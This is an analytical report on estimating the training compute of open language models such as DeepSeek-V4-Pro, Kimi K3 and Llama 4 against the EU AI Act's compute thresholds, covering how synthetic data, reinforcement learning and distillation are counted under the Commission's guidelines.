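Meta's largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, belongs on the list only if Meta releases its weights. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article on the Llama 4 launch, gives it 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion and notes that Meta gave no release date. Epoch estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still training. That figure matches training 288 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, and Meta described the Llama 4 data as more than 30 trillion tokens. Meta also said Behemoth trained on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that rate, the run would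 pass 10^25 FLOP after nine days and reach Epoch's estimate after about seven weeks.

### How many tokens it takes to reach the line

Turning the formula around gives the number of tokens at which a model reaches 10^25 FLOP:

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × active parameters)

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 4.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
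| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 33 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 40 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 45 trillion |

For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, every figure in the third column is ten times higher. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on 41 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

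Mixture-of-experts models tend to fall below the threshold because each token uses only a few of the experts, so developers can add parameters without adding much arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes V4-Pro as having 384 specialised experts in each expert layer, of which each token passes through six. About 3% of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token.

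DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but training it took about 290 billion operations per token, compared with 2,430 billion for Llama. Even with twice as many training tokens, its total compute was about a quarter of Llama's.

Most open models stay below the threshold because they combine a few tens of billions of active parameters with a limited amount of training data. A model with 17 billion active parameters would need almost 100 trillion tokens to cross it, more than twice the largest token count in the table. A mixture-of-experts model can still cross the threshold if it has enough active parameters, as Behemoth would after 5.8 trillion tokens.

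Calculating compute from total parameters would be even more misleading here than for DeepSeek-V3. It would put V4-Pro at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and V4.1-Flash at 1.5 × 10^26, both above the American thresholds as well. Kimi K2, which has a trillion total parameters, would come to 9.3 × 10^25.

The margin is also narrowing from one generation to the next. Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek went from 37 to 49 billion active parameters and from 14.8 to 33 trillion training tokens, which nearly tripled the compute. Another increase of the same proportion would take DeepSeek to almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

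### Models under the line

Meta's Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as much training compute as Llama 4 Maverick, although Scout is the smaller model. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion per token, so the difference in compute comes from the number of training tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which assesses how much Meta discloses, takes the token counts from Meta's model card and lists about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

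Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page that carries Meta's model card, gives 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, for pretraining only. If the chips had run at the 390 trillion operations per second that Meta reports for Behemoth, Scout would have taken 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Maverick 3.3 × 10^24. These estimates also rank Scout above Maverick, but they are 72% and 49% higher than the token-based ones. Meta's chips may have run more slowly on the smaller models, or the hours may include work that the token counts leave out. Scout is below 10^25 FLOP by either method. To pass that threshold in the reported hours, its chips would have had to average about 556 trillion operations per second, well above the 380 to 430 trillion that Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B.

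Kimi K2, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an even larger margin. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model took 13 times as much compute, almost entirely because it has more active parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives two active parameter counts for the model, 8 billion per token while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes an answer. The model has two halves, and most prompt tokens go through only the first because the model does not have to predict what follows them. In training, it has to predict the next token at nearly every position, so both halves run and 16 billion is the right count. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

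The estimate for V4.1-Flash leaves out several smaller parts of training. DeepSeek trained a separate image encoder from scratch and, after pretraining, a module that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead. Even if everything left out used as much compute as the main run, the model would still be below the threshold.

DeepSeek's own FLOP figures can also mislead. In a chart of the operations needed to write one token, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. This weighting is sensible for comparing running costs, but a provider could not use it for a training total because it does not fit the Commission's rule on precision.

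Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B are dense models that fall much closer to the threshold. On Epoch's figure, Qwen2.5 72B is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP below it, or roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. If the true figure were 30% higher, the model would be just over the threshold, at 1.03 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 70B is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below, or nearly 9 trillion tokens, although its chip-hours are consistent with a higher total. Both models came out in 2024, so their developers also have until 2027 to bring them into line with the Act. The developers' obligations at that point will depend partly on whether they count these models as systemic-risk models.

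### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold. Training on one trillion more tokens, a 3% increase, would have closed the gap.

DeepSeek rounds active parameters to the nearest billion and tokens to the nearest trillion, but this rounding doesn't explain why the estimate falls below the 10^25 threshold. The estimate is only 9.95 × 10^24 even with the highest values that would round to 49 billion and 33 trillion.

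The operations that the formula leaves out matter more. DeepSeek's own count for DeepSeek-V3 was 13% above the formula's result, perhaps partly because of an extra module that V4-Pro also has. With the same gap, V4-Pro's pretraining would have taken 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP.

The settings in *DeepSeek-V4* allow a second check, based on the comparisons between tokens in attention, which the formula also omits. V4-Pro reduces the computation for these comparisons by compressing the context. In about half of its layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry and, once sparse attention is switched on, compares each new token with at most 1,024 of these entries. In the others, it merges every 128 tokens and compares each new token with all the resulting entries. Every layer also compares each new token directly with the latest 128 tokens. The comparisons use 128 sets of queries, each 512 numbers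 wide. For each new token, attending to one entry therefore takes about 4 × 128 × 512 operations per layer in the forward pass, and three times as many with the backward pass included.

Over 61 layers, this adds roughly 6% to the formula's total at the 4,000-token length DeepSeek started training with, and about 12% at 64,000 tokens. The formula also counts the embedding table, which makes up at most 2% of the active parameters, and removing it lowers the total. The result is between about 1.01 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

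Both rough calculations put V4-Pro slightly over 10^25 FLOP, and any further compute makes it more likely that the model crossed the threshold. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in the model's error during training, after which it returned the model to an earlier state. It then trained for a while in a mode that chose the experts in advance, which required an extra forward pass. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible, but it matters a little when the margin is 3%.

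Post-training adds more compute. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of the model for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then distilled them into a single final model. How much of this compute counts depends on the Commission's rules for reinforcement learning and distillation, but the counted part would have to stay below 3% of pretraining compute to keep the total under the threshold, even if the formula were exact.

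DeepSeek could still report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and be within the 30% accuracy that the Commission asks for. A regulator would get the same number from the technical report with simple arithmetic. Whether V4-Pro has systemic risk under the Act therefore depends on how carefully someone counts its training compute, and DeepSeek has the best information for counting it.

The transition period does not cover this DeepSeek model, because it came out in 2026. According to Digital Magazin, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows, or can reasonably expect, that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP. A provider planning to train a model with 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens would know before training starts that it will end up very close to that threshold.

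### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's successor to K2. On its launch page, Kimi called K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the full weights by 27 July 2026. According to *Kimi K3*, the arxiviq newsletter's summary of the technical report, 104 billion parameters are active for each token. That is more than three times as many as in K2 and twice as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

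At this size, training takes about 620 billion operations per token, so K3 reaches 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. Whether it crosses that threshold therefore depends on how many tokens it was trained on. The estimate would be 9.7 × 10^24 with the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot AI used for K2, the same as for V4-Pro. It would be 2.1 × 10^25 with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and 2.8 × 10^25 with the 45 trillion used for V4.1-Flash.

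K3 is therefore probably over the lower threshold. To stay under it, Moonshot AI would have had to use no more data than it did a year earlier, while the other large open models of 2026 in the table used at least 32 trillion tokens. Pretraining alone would not reach the American threshold, which would take 160 trillion tokens.

If K3 is over the threshold, the full set of duties applied from the day the model came onto the EU market. The weights were due to be released six days before the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.

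### Small models and the 10^23 line

The lower European threshold, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, falls among much smaller open models. *UberWeb* lists training compute estimates that outsiders calculated for a range of small open models from their parameter and token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | Against 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | Under |
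| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 | Under |
| Tri-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | Just under |
| LFM2 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | Over |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | Over |
| Granite 4.0 micro | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | Over |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Over |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Over |

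As in the Commission's own examples, the amount of training text can affect compute more than the size of the model does. Tri-7B, from the Korean company Trillion Labs, took a quarter of the compute of the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. A developer with 2 trillion tokens can train a model of up to about 8 billion parameters without exceeding 10^23 FLOP. With the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, the limit is less than 500 million parameters.

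A dense model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3 reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 46 billion parameters. That is smaller than Qwen2.5 72B and about a ninth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch lists 33 open and closed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To find them, its staff reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for a run of that size, searched for high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. They do not separately count versions that other developers built on a listed model, so all the variants of Llama 3.1 405B count as one.

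Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no number and infers from the models' performance and the companies' resources that they must be above the threshold. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The open models among the 33 include Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2.

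For lesser-known developers, Epoch looked for models that scored at least as well as weaker models already known to be over 10^25 FLOP. This search would miss a model that used that much compute but scored poorly. Such a model would still be over the legal threshold, since the presumption depends on compute, not performance.

The count is also out of date, because the newest models on the page are from mid-2025, before Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a year of new commercial models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

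Epoch's list has two models above 10^26 FLOP, both closed at release. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It separately extends the trend to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If open models follow, the first to cross the US threshold of 10^26 will probably have far more active parameters than today's. A developer would need to train on 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with 104 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K3, or 58 trillion with Behemoth's 288 billion. The latter is about 30% more tokens than DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

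## How synthetic data and reinforcement learning count

Compute beyond pretraining can take a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro over 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 of the Act includes in the cumulative total the computation used in all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning.

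The European Commission explains in Annex A.1 of the guidelines that it cannot list every activity that counts toward training compute, because the methods vary widely and change quickly. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters always counts.

### What the provider has to count

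The rule for synthetic data depends on whether the data are public. If they are not, the provider counts the forward passes that produced them, including those for text it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best 10.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Counts towards 10^23 FLOP |
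|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | No |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No | No |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | No |

Reinforcement learning uses helpers such as reward models, which score finished answers, and value functions, which predict the score an unfinished answer will get.

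The two columns differ because the lower threshold counts only parameter updates, and generating text does not update the parameters of the model later trained on it.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters generated half of those tokens, which took another 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The company compares only the first figure with the 10^23 threshold and stays below it, although generating the data took more compute than training the model. The cumulative total of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP matters only for the systemic-risk threshold, which is about 40 times that total.

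Annex A.1 also counts the compute used for discarded samples, but not for failed experiments in generating data. If a company generates a trillion tokens of maths problems and trains on the best tenth, it counts the compute used to generate all of them, but if it decides the batch is useless and deletes it, it counts none. A company close to the threshold therefore has a reason to delete a poor batch completely, even if a small part of it was usable.

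Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that excluding discarded branches of a project lets developers leave much of their work uncounted. They would count all compute used to develop the final system, apart from a few exemptions, and require an itemised report justifying each exemption. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and method, but does not ask them to justify each exclusion.

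Casper and colleagues would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it. Annex A.1 exempts adversarial testing but not this kind of fine-tuning, which counts because it changes the parameters.

### The cost of generating text

A model needs only a forward pass to write a token, so it uses about two operations per active parameter:

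C ≈ 2 × P × S

Here P is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the text, and S is the number of tokens it generates, including those the developer discards. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so generating a text takes about a third as much compute as training the same model on it. If the generating model has more than three times as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating each token takes more compute than training on it.

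The writing model also has to read its instructions and any source material. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, study rewriting, in which a model turns an existing document into, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. They assume the new version is as long as the original, so the model reads one token for every token it writes, and the compute doubles to 4 × P × S. The Commission does not mention reading separately, but it counts the forward passes used to generate the data, and a model cannot rewrite a document without processing it first.

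Suppose a company trains a model with 32 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, 12 trillion of which are private synthetic data generated by a model with 100 billion active parameters.

- Training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- Generation: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total: about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP

The generated data puts the company over the threshold. If the same 12 trillion tokens were public, its total would stay at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

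This calculation assumes that the prompts were short and that the company kept every token it generated. If the 12 trillion tokens were rewrites of existing documents, generation would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company kept only one token in ten, as in the Commission's example, it would have generated 120 trillion tokens. Generating them would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as the training.

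The company may not know P if it paid for access to another firm's closed model, because the number of active parameters is probably a trade secret. With 50 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the total in the example would be 8.9 × 10^24, under the threshold. The two totals differ by 12%, well within the 30% error margin, so the company could report either one in good faith.

The Commission's AI Office published a draft for consultation, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, in April 2025. It allowed reasonable compute estimates for data that came from someone else's model or from a third party, since the provider might not know the model's compute or how many samples the supplier had rejected. The final guidelines have no such allowance, only the general error margin. Casper and colleagues suggest using the market price of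 compute to estimate how much compute a paid model used.

Chip hours are a poor basis for estimating the compute used in generation, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips may spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Roberts and colleagues note that FLOP is a reasonable measure of the cost of generation only when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it often is with large batches and short texts. A provider that applied the utilisation rate of its training run to its generation hours could report far too many operations.

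The final guidelines also changed when a provider has to include this compute. The AI Office draft would have required an estimate of only pretraining compute before the main run starts. The final version requires an estimate of cumulative compute at that point, so the company in the example would have to include the compute for its synthetic data in the forecast and notify the Commission. Under the draft, it could have started training with a forecast of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and notified later.

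### Public and private data

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exclude text collected from the web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a model wrote, but it does not apply to a dataset labelled as synthetic. Roberts and colleagues used FinePhrase, a public collection of web pages rewritten by a model whose identity and parameter count they knew. Anyone who trains on FinePhrase could calculate the compute used to generate it, but the exclusion still covers it.

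The threshold is meant to find the most capable models, and treating public and private synthetic data differently does not serve that purpose well, because the model in the worked example learns the same things from its 12 trillion tokens whether or not anyone else can download them.

One public dataset shows how much compute the exclusion can leave out. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a set of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The largest dense model the team trained on it has about 600 million parameters and took roughly 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP to train by the usual formula. The model that wrote SYNTH's questions has 12 billion parameters. If a model of that size had written the whole dataset, generation would have taken 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the training compute.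 Because SYNTH is public, none of the generation compute counts for anyone who trains on it.

The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia text and the other on text from PDF documents, even after both got some extra training in answering questions. This gap probably overstates SYNTH's advantage, because the two other models did no better than chance on a standard knowledge test. But the SYNTH model also came within 5 points of Qwen3 0.6B, an Alibaba model of the same size trained on roughly 200 times as many tokens. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge.

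The best argument for the exclusion is practical. Casper and colleagues also want to exempt free, open resources, because records of their production are often inconsistent and anyone can already reach the level of capability they provide. On this view, the count should measure what a developer adds to what is already freely available.

That argument is weaker when the developer published the data itself. Annex A.1 does not specify who must have generated public data or how long they must have been public. The company in the example could put its 12 trillion tokens in a public repository and claim a total of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Giving the data to competitors would deter most developers of closed models. It would deter a developer that already gives away its weights less, and that developer could keep the open-source exemptions and avoid the systemic-risk duties. Casper and colleagues suggest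 that regulators consider counting resources that the same developer released shortly before it began work on the model, for example within six months. The Commission could reach a similar result through its general rule, since the compute contributed to the model's capabilities, but the text of the exclusion favours the developer.

### Does generation compute add capability?

Microsoft wanted the Commission to drop the requirement to track generation compute. It made the request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry in June 2025, after the consultation on the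 draft guidelines had closed and before the Commission issued the final version.

Microsoft argued that there is "no direct connection" between the compute used to generate synthetic data and the data in the final pretraining mixture, because a developer is unlikely to use all of a generated dataset and cannot technically isolate the compute behind the part it uses. This claim is narrower than saying that generation compute has no link to capability. Because the threshold is meant to identify capable models, the objection matters most if the broader claim is also true.

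The second reason is weak for data that a developer generates itself. To estimate the compute, the developer needs only the number of tokens generated and the model's number of active parameters, and it can record both when it runs the job. It also doesn't have to separate the data it used from the data it didn't, since the Commission counts both. Reuse is harder to account for, because a developer may train several models on the same generated dataset and Annex A.1 has no rule for dividing the compute among them. Read literally, the annex counts the full amount toward each model.

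As for the first reason, discarding text does not remove the connection. A developer that generates ten solutions to a problem and keeps the best one uses the other nine to get better data. There is no connection, however, when a developer discards text for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having generated more than it had room for.

Roberts and colleagues tested the broader claim by training small models on mixtures of ordinary web text and rewrites, varying the share of rewrites from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each training run used between 3 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 FLOP. From the results, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its number of training tokens and the share of rewrites. They then used the formula to find the best share for each total compute budget, counting the compute used for rewriting as part of that budget.

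For general web text, the best share of rewritten data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. Some rewriting therefore reduces the error more than spending the same operations on more ordinary text, even when the compute for rewriting comes out of the training budget. The best share was higher for other subjects, levelling off at about 77% for question answering and reaching 100% for maths and code within the range of the first experiments.

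To check the prediction, Roberts and colleagues trained four models at 10^22 FLOP with the same number of parameters and tokens, but with rewrites making up 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The 32% model had the lowest error on general web text, at 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained without rewrites. Bits per byte is the amount of information a model needs to encode text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model that wrote the rewrites scored 0.972, but it took about ten times as much compute to train, and the 32% model beat it on 10 of the 16 kinds of text in the test.

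Part of this gain comes from the writing model's earlier training on specialised maths and code that the web text lacked, which probably explains why training only on rewrites worked best for those subjects. A second set of experiments removed that advantage by using writing models that were the same size as the model being trained and had been trained only on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. Models trained partly on these rewrites still did better than the best run on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Since the writing models had no extra training data, the improvement came from the generation itself, which contradicts the broader version of Microsoft's claim.

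If the writing model is as large as the model in training, rewriting 32% of the tokens adds about 21% to the training compute. This would bring a model that took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train to a cumulative total of 1.03 × 10^25. It is uncertain whether 32% is still the right share at that scale, because the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues used a thousandth of the compute at the systemic-risk threshold.

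The evidence supports a weaker objection, that capability does not rise in proportion to generation compute. *It's All Training* cites an earlier study, BeyondWeb, which found diminishing returns, at a fixed compute budget, from using models with more than about 3 billion parameters to write the data. If the company in the worked example had used a model of that size, generating 12 trillion tokens would have taken only 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and its total would be 7.8 × 10^24 instead of 1.01 × 10^25. The two versions of the company's model might be almost equally capable, yet only the one with the higher total would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Rewriting is a simple task, though, and a small model may be a much worse choice for writing difficult maths solutions or long programs.

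### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores on its own attempts at a task. These attempts closely resemble private synthetic data because a model generates them, the developer keeps them, and the model trains on them.

The final guidelines do not mention these attempts, but the case for counting them towards 10^25 FLOP is strong. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and these attempts do. Recital 97 of the Act lists reinforcement learning among the methods for training general-purpose models, and the AI Office draft included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements determine the scores, as part of training. Annex A.1 also excludes the training of reward models and value functions, which would have little purpose if the rest of reinforcement learning did not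 count.

For each token of an attempt, the model uses about two operations per active parameter to write it and six to train on it:

C ≈ 8 × P × S

If the developer trains on each attempt once, reinforcement learning takes a third more compute per token than pretraining. If the developer discards some attempts, it still counts the compute used to generate them.

Scoring adds little compute if a program checks the answers. A reward model must read each attempt, which takes about two operations per reward-model parameter for each token. Annex A.1 excludes the compute for training the reward model but does not mention the compute for running it. Under the general rule, the compute for running it should count, since the scores determine how the parameters change. Counting it would raise the factor from 8 to 10 if the reward model is as large as the model being trained.

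Training on the model's attempts during reinforcement learning clearly counts toward the 10^23 threshold. The compute used to generate those attempts probably doesn't count if the Commission treats them like other synthetic data, but a provider could argue that generating them is part of the parameter update. Generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, so the question would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

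By this formula, reinforcement learning adds 10% to pretraining compute when the attempts contain 7.5% as many tokens as the pretraining data. For Kimi K2, which was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, that is about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 120 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only about 0.75 trillion to use up its 3% margin.

For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took about 0.2% of the chip-hours. Its share of FLOP may be even smaller if the chips did fewer operations per second while the model was generating text than during pretraining. The 0.2% share fits the AI Office's assumption, when it drafted its guidelines in April 2025, that pretraining still made up the "vast majority" of cumulative compute for the most advanced models.

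But DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, so its share is a poor guide to later models. The specialist versions behind V4-Pro must have needed many more attempts than a single model would. The AI Office warned that its focus on the large pretraining run was especially likely to change as the technology developed.

Developers can also move some of this work into pretraining. SYNTH contains questions, answers and worked reasoning of the kind that models usually learn in post-training, and *It's All Training* reports that its models had no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Removing the reasoning from the data lowered the 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. Since SYNTH is public, the compute that produced its reasoning does not count towards any model's total. If a developer had its own model write similar reasoning during reinforcement learning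 and kept it private, that compute would count.

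## How distillation counts

In distillation, a developer uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student, which is usually smaller. The two common methods use the teacher differently.

One way to distill a model is to train the student on text that the teacher writes. The teacher answers questions or solves problems, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, as it would with any other text. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it works even with a closed model that the developer can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface.

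The other is to match the teacher's probabilities, which usually requires the teacher's weights. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training uses only the word that came next, Canberra. The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, and the student learns to reproduce the whole list, including which wrong answers are more plausible. The teacher can process existing text instead of generating its own, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

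### The rule in Annex A.1

Under Annex A.1, a provider need not count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". "Parent model" is the European Commission's term for the teacher. The exclusion covers training the teacher but not running it. If the teacher generates private text for the student, the provider counts the forward passes that produced the text, as it would for any other private synthetic data.

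Suppose a company trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A dense teacher model like Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates one trillion of those tokens.

- Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Running the teacher: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- Total: about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The company counts only the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP that updated the student's parameters, which already exceeds the 10^23 threshold that indicates a general-purpose model. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was more than 50 times as much.

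The exclusion is less certain if the student contains part of the teacher, as when a developer deletes some of the teacher's layers and trains the rest to imitate the original. Another clause of Annex A.1 requires providers to count the compute behind any existing weights they build into a model, for example by using them as the starting point for training. The Commission does not explain which clause prevails when a student both learns from the teacher and inherits its weights. Counting the teacher's training compute seems the better answer, because that training produced the inherited weights. On that view, the count for the student in the example would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, however many layers the developer had deleted.

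### Running the teacher only for its probabilities

Annex A.1 does not mention forward passes that produce probabilities and no text. They can be expensive, because the teacher has to process every token on which the student imitates it. If the company in the example matched probabilities on all 15 trillion tokens, the teacher's passes would take

2 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

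That exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold even without the student's own training. If these passes count, an 8-billion-parameter model is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its total without them is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributes to capabilities, which favors counting the teacher's passes, since they exist only to improve the student. The exclusion for teachers covers the compute used to train them, and it would be odd to count a teacher's passes when it writes an answer but not when it supplies probabilities for the same purpose. A provider could reply that probabilities are not synthetic data in the usual sense, and that the Commission presents its exclusions as examples, so others may exist. The case for counting is stronger. A cautious provider would count the passes, and one close to the threshold would do well to ask the AI Office.

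The choice of teacher matters as much as the legal answer. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it would need only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to supply probabilities for the same 15 trillion tokens.

| What the company counts for its 8-billion-parameter student | Total (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10^23 | Under |
| Plus one trillion private tokens written by the 405-billion-parameter teacher | 1.5 × 10^24 | Under |
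| Plus probabilities for every token from DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Under |
| Plus probabilities for every token from the 405-billion-parameter teacher | 1.3 × 10^25 | Over |
| Plus the 405-billion-parameter teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10^25 | Over |

Each row after the first adds one item to the student's training. Annex A.1 appears to rule out the last row.

### Do the guidelines add the teacher's training compute?

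The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring anyone who transforms a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, for example by distilling or quantising it (storing its weights as less precise numbers), to include the FLOP used to create the original. On this reading, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is also a general-purpose model.

DLA Piper is right about quantised models. They keep the original weights at lower precision, so the compute that produced those weights also produced the variant. A distilled student normally has different weights, which the teacher's training never updated. The compute from that training therefore doesn't count towards the 10^23 threshold, and Annex A.1 explicitly excludes it from the cumulative total. The text supports leaving the teacher's compute out of both counts unless the student inherits the teacher's weights.

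The two readings differ most for very small students. Training a model with 300 million parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^23 threshold. If its teacher were a general-purpose model, DLA Piper would classify the student as one too. Under Annex A.1, the student's low FLOP count weighs against that classification, although it could still qualify if it proved unusually versatile.

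DLA Piper's result is better supported when one company makes both models, but the support comes from Section 2.2 of the guidelines, not from the compute count.

### When a provider distils its own model

Section 2.2 lists distillation, quantisation and weight merging as techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. The European Commission therefore defines a model broadly. According to Orrick, this means that the original provider's later work on a model never creates a new one.

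If a company's teacher model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and a student counts as a later stage of it, the systemic-risk duties therefore extend to the student, even if the student took only 10^23 FLOP to train. The company would have to include the student in its risk assessment and could not claim the open-source exemptions for it. The rule can also favour the provider, because a student released in 2026 might inherit the 2027 deadline of a teacher that was on the market before August 2025.

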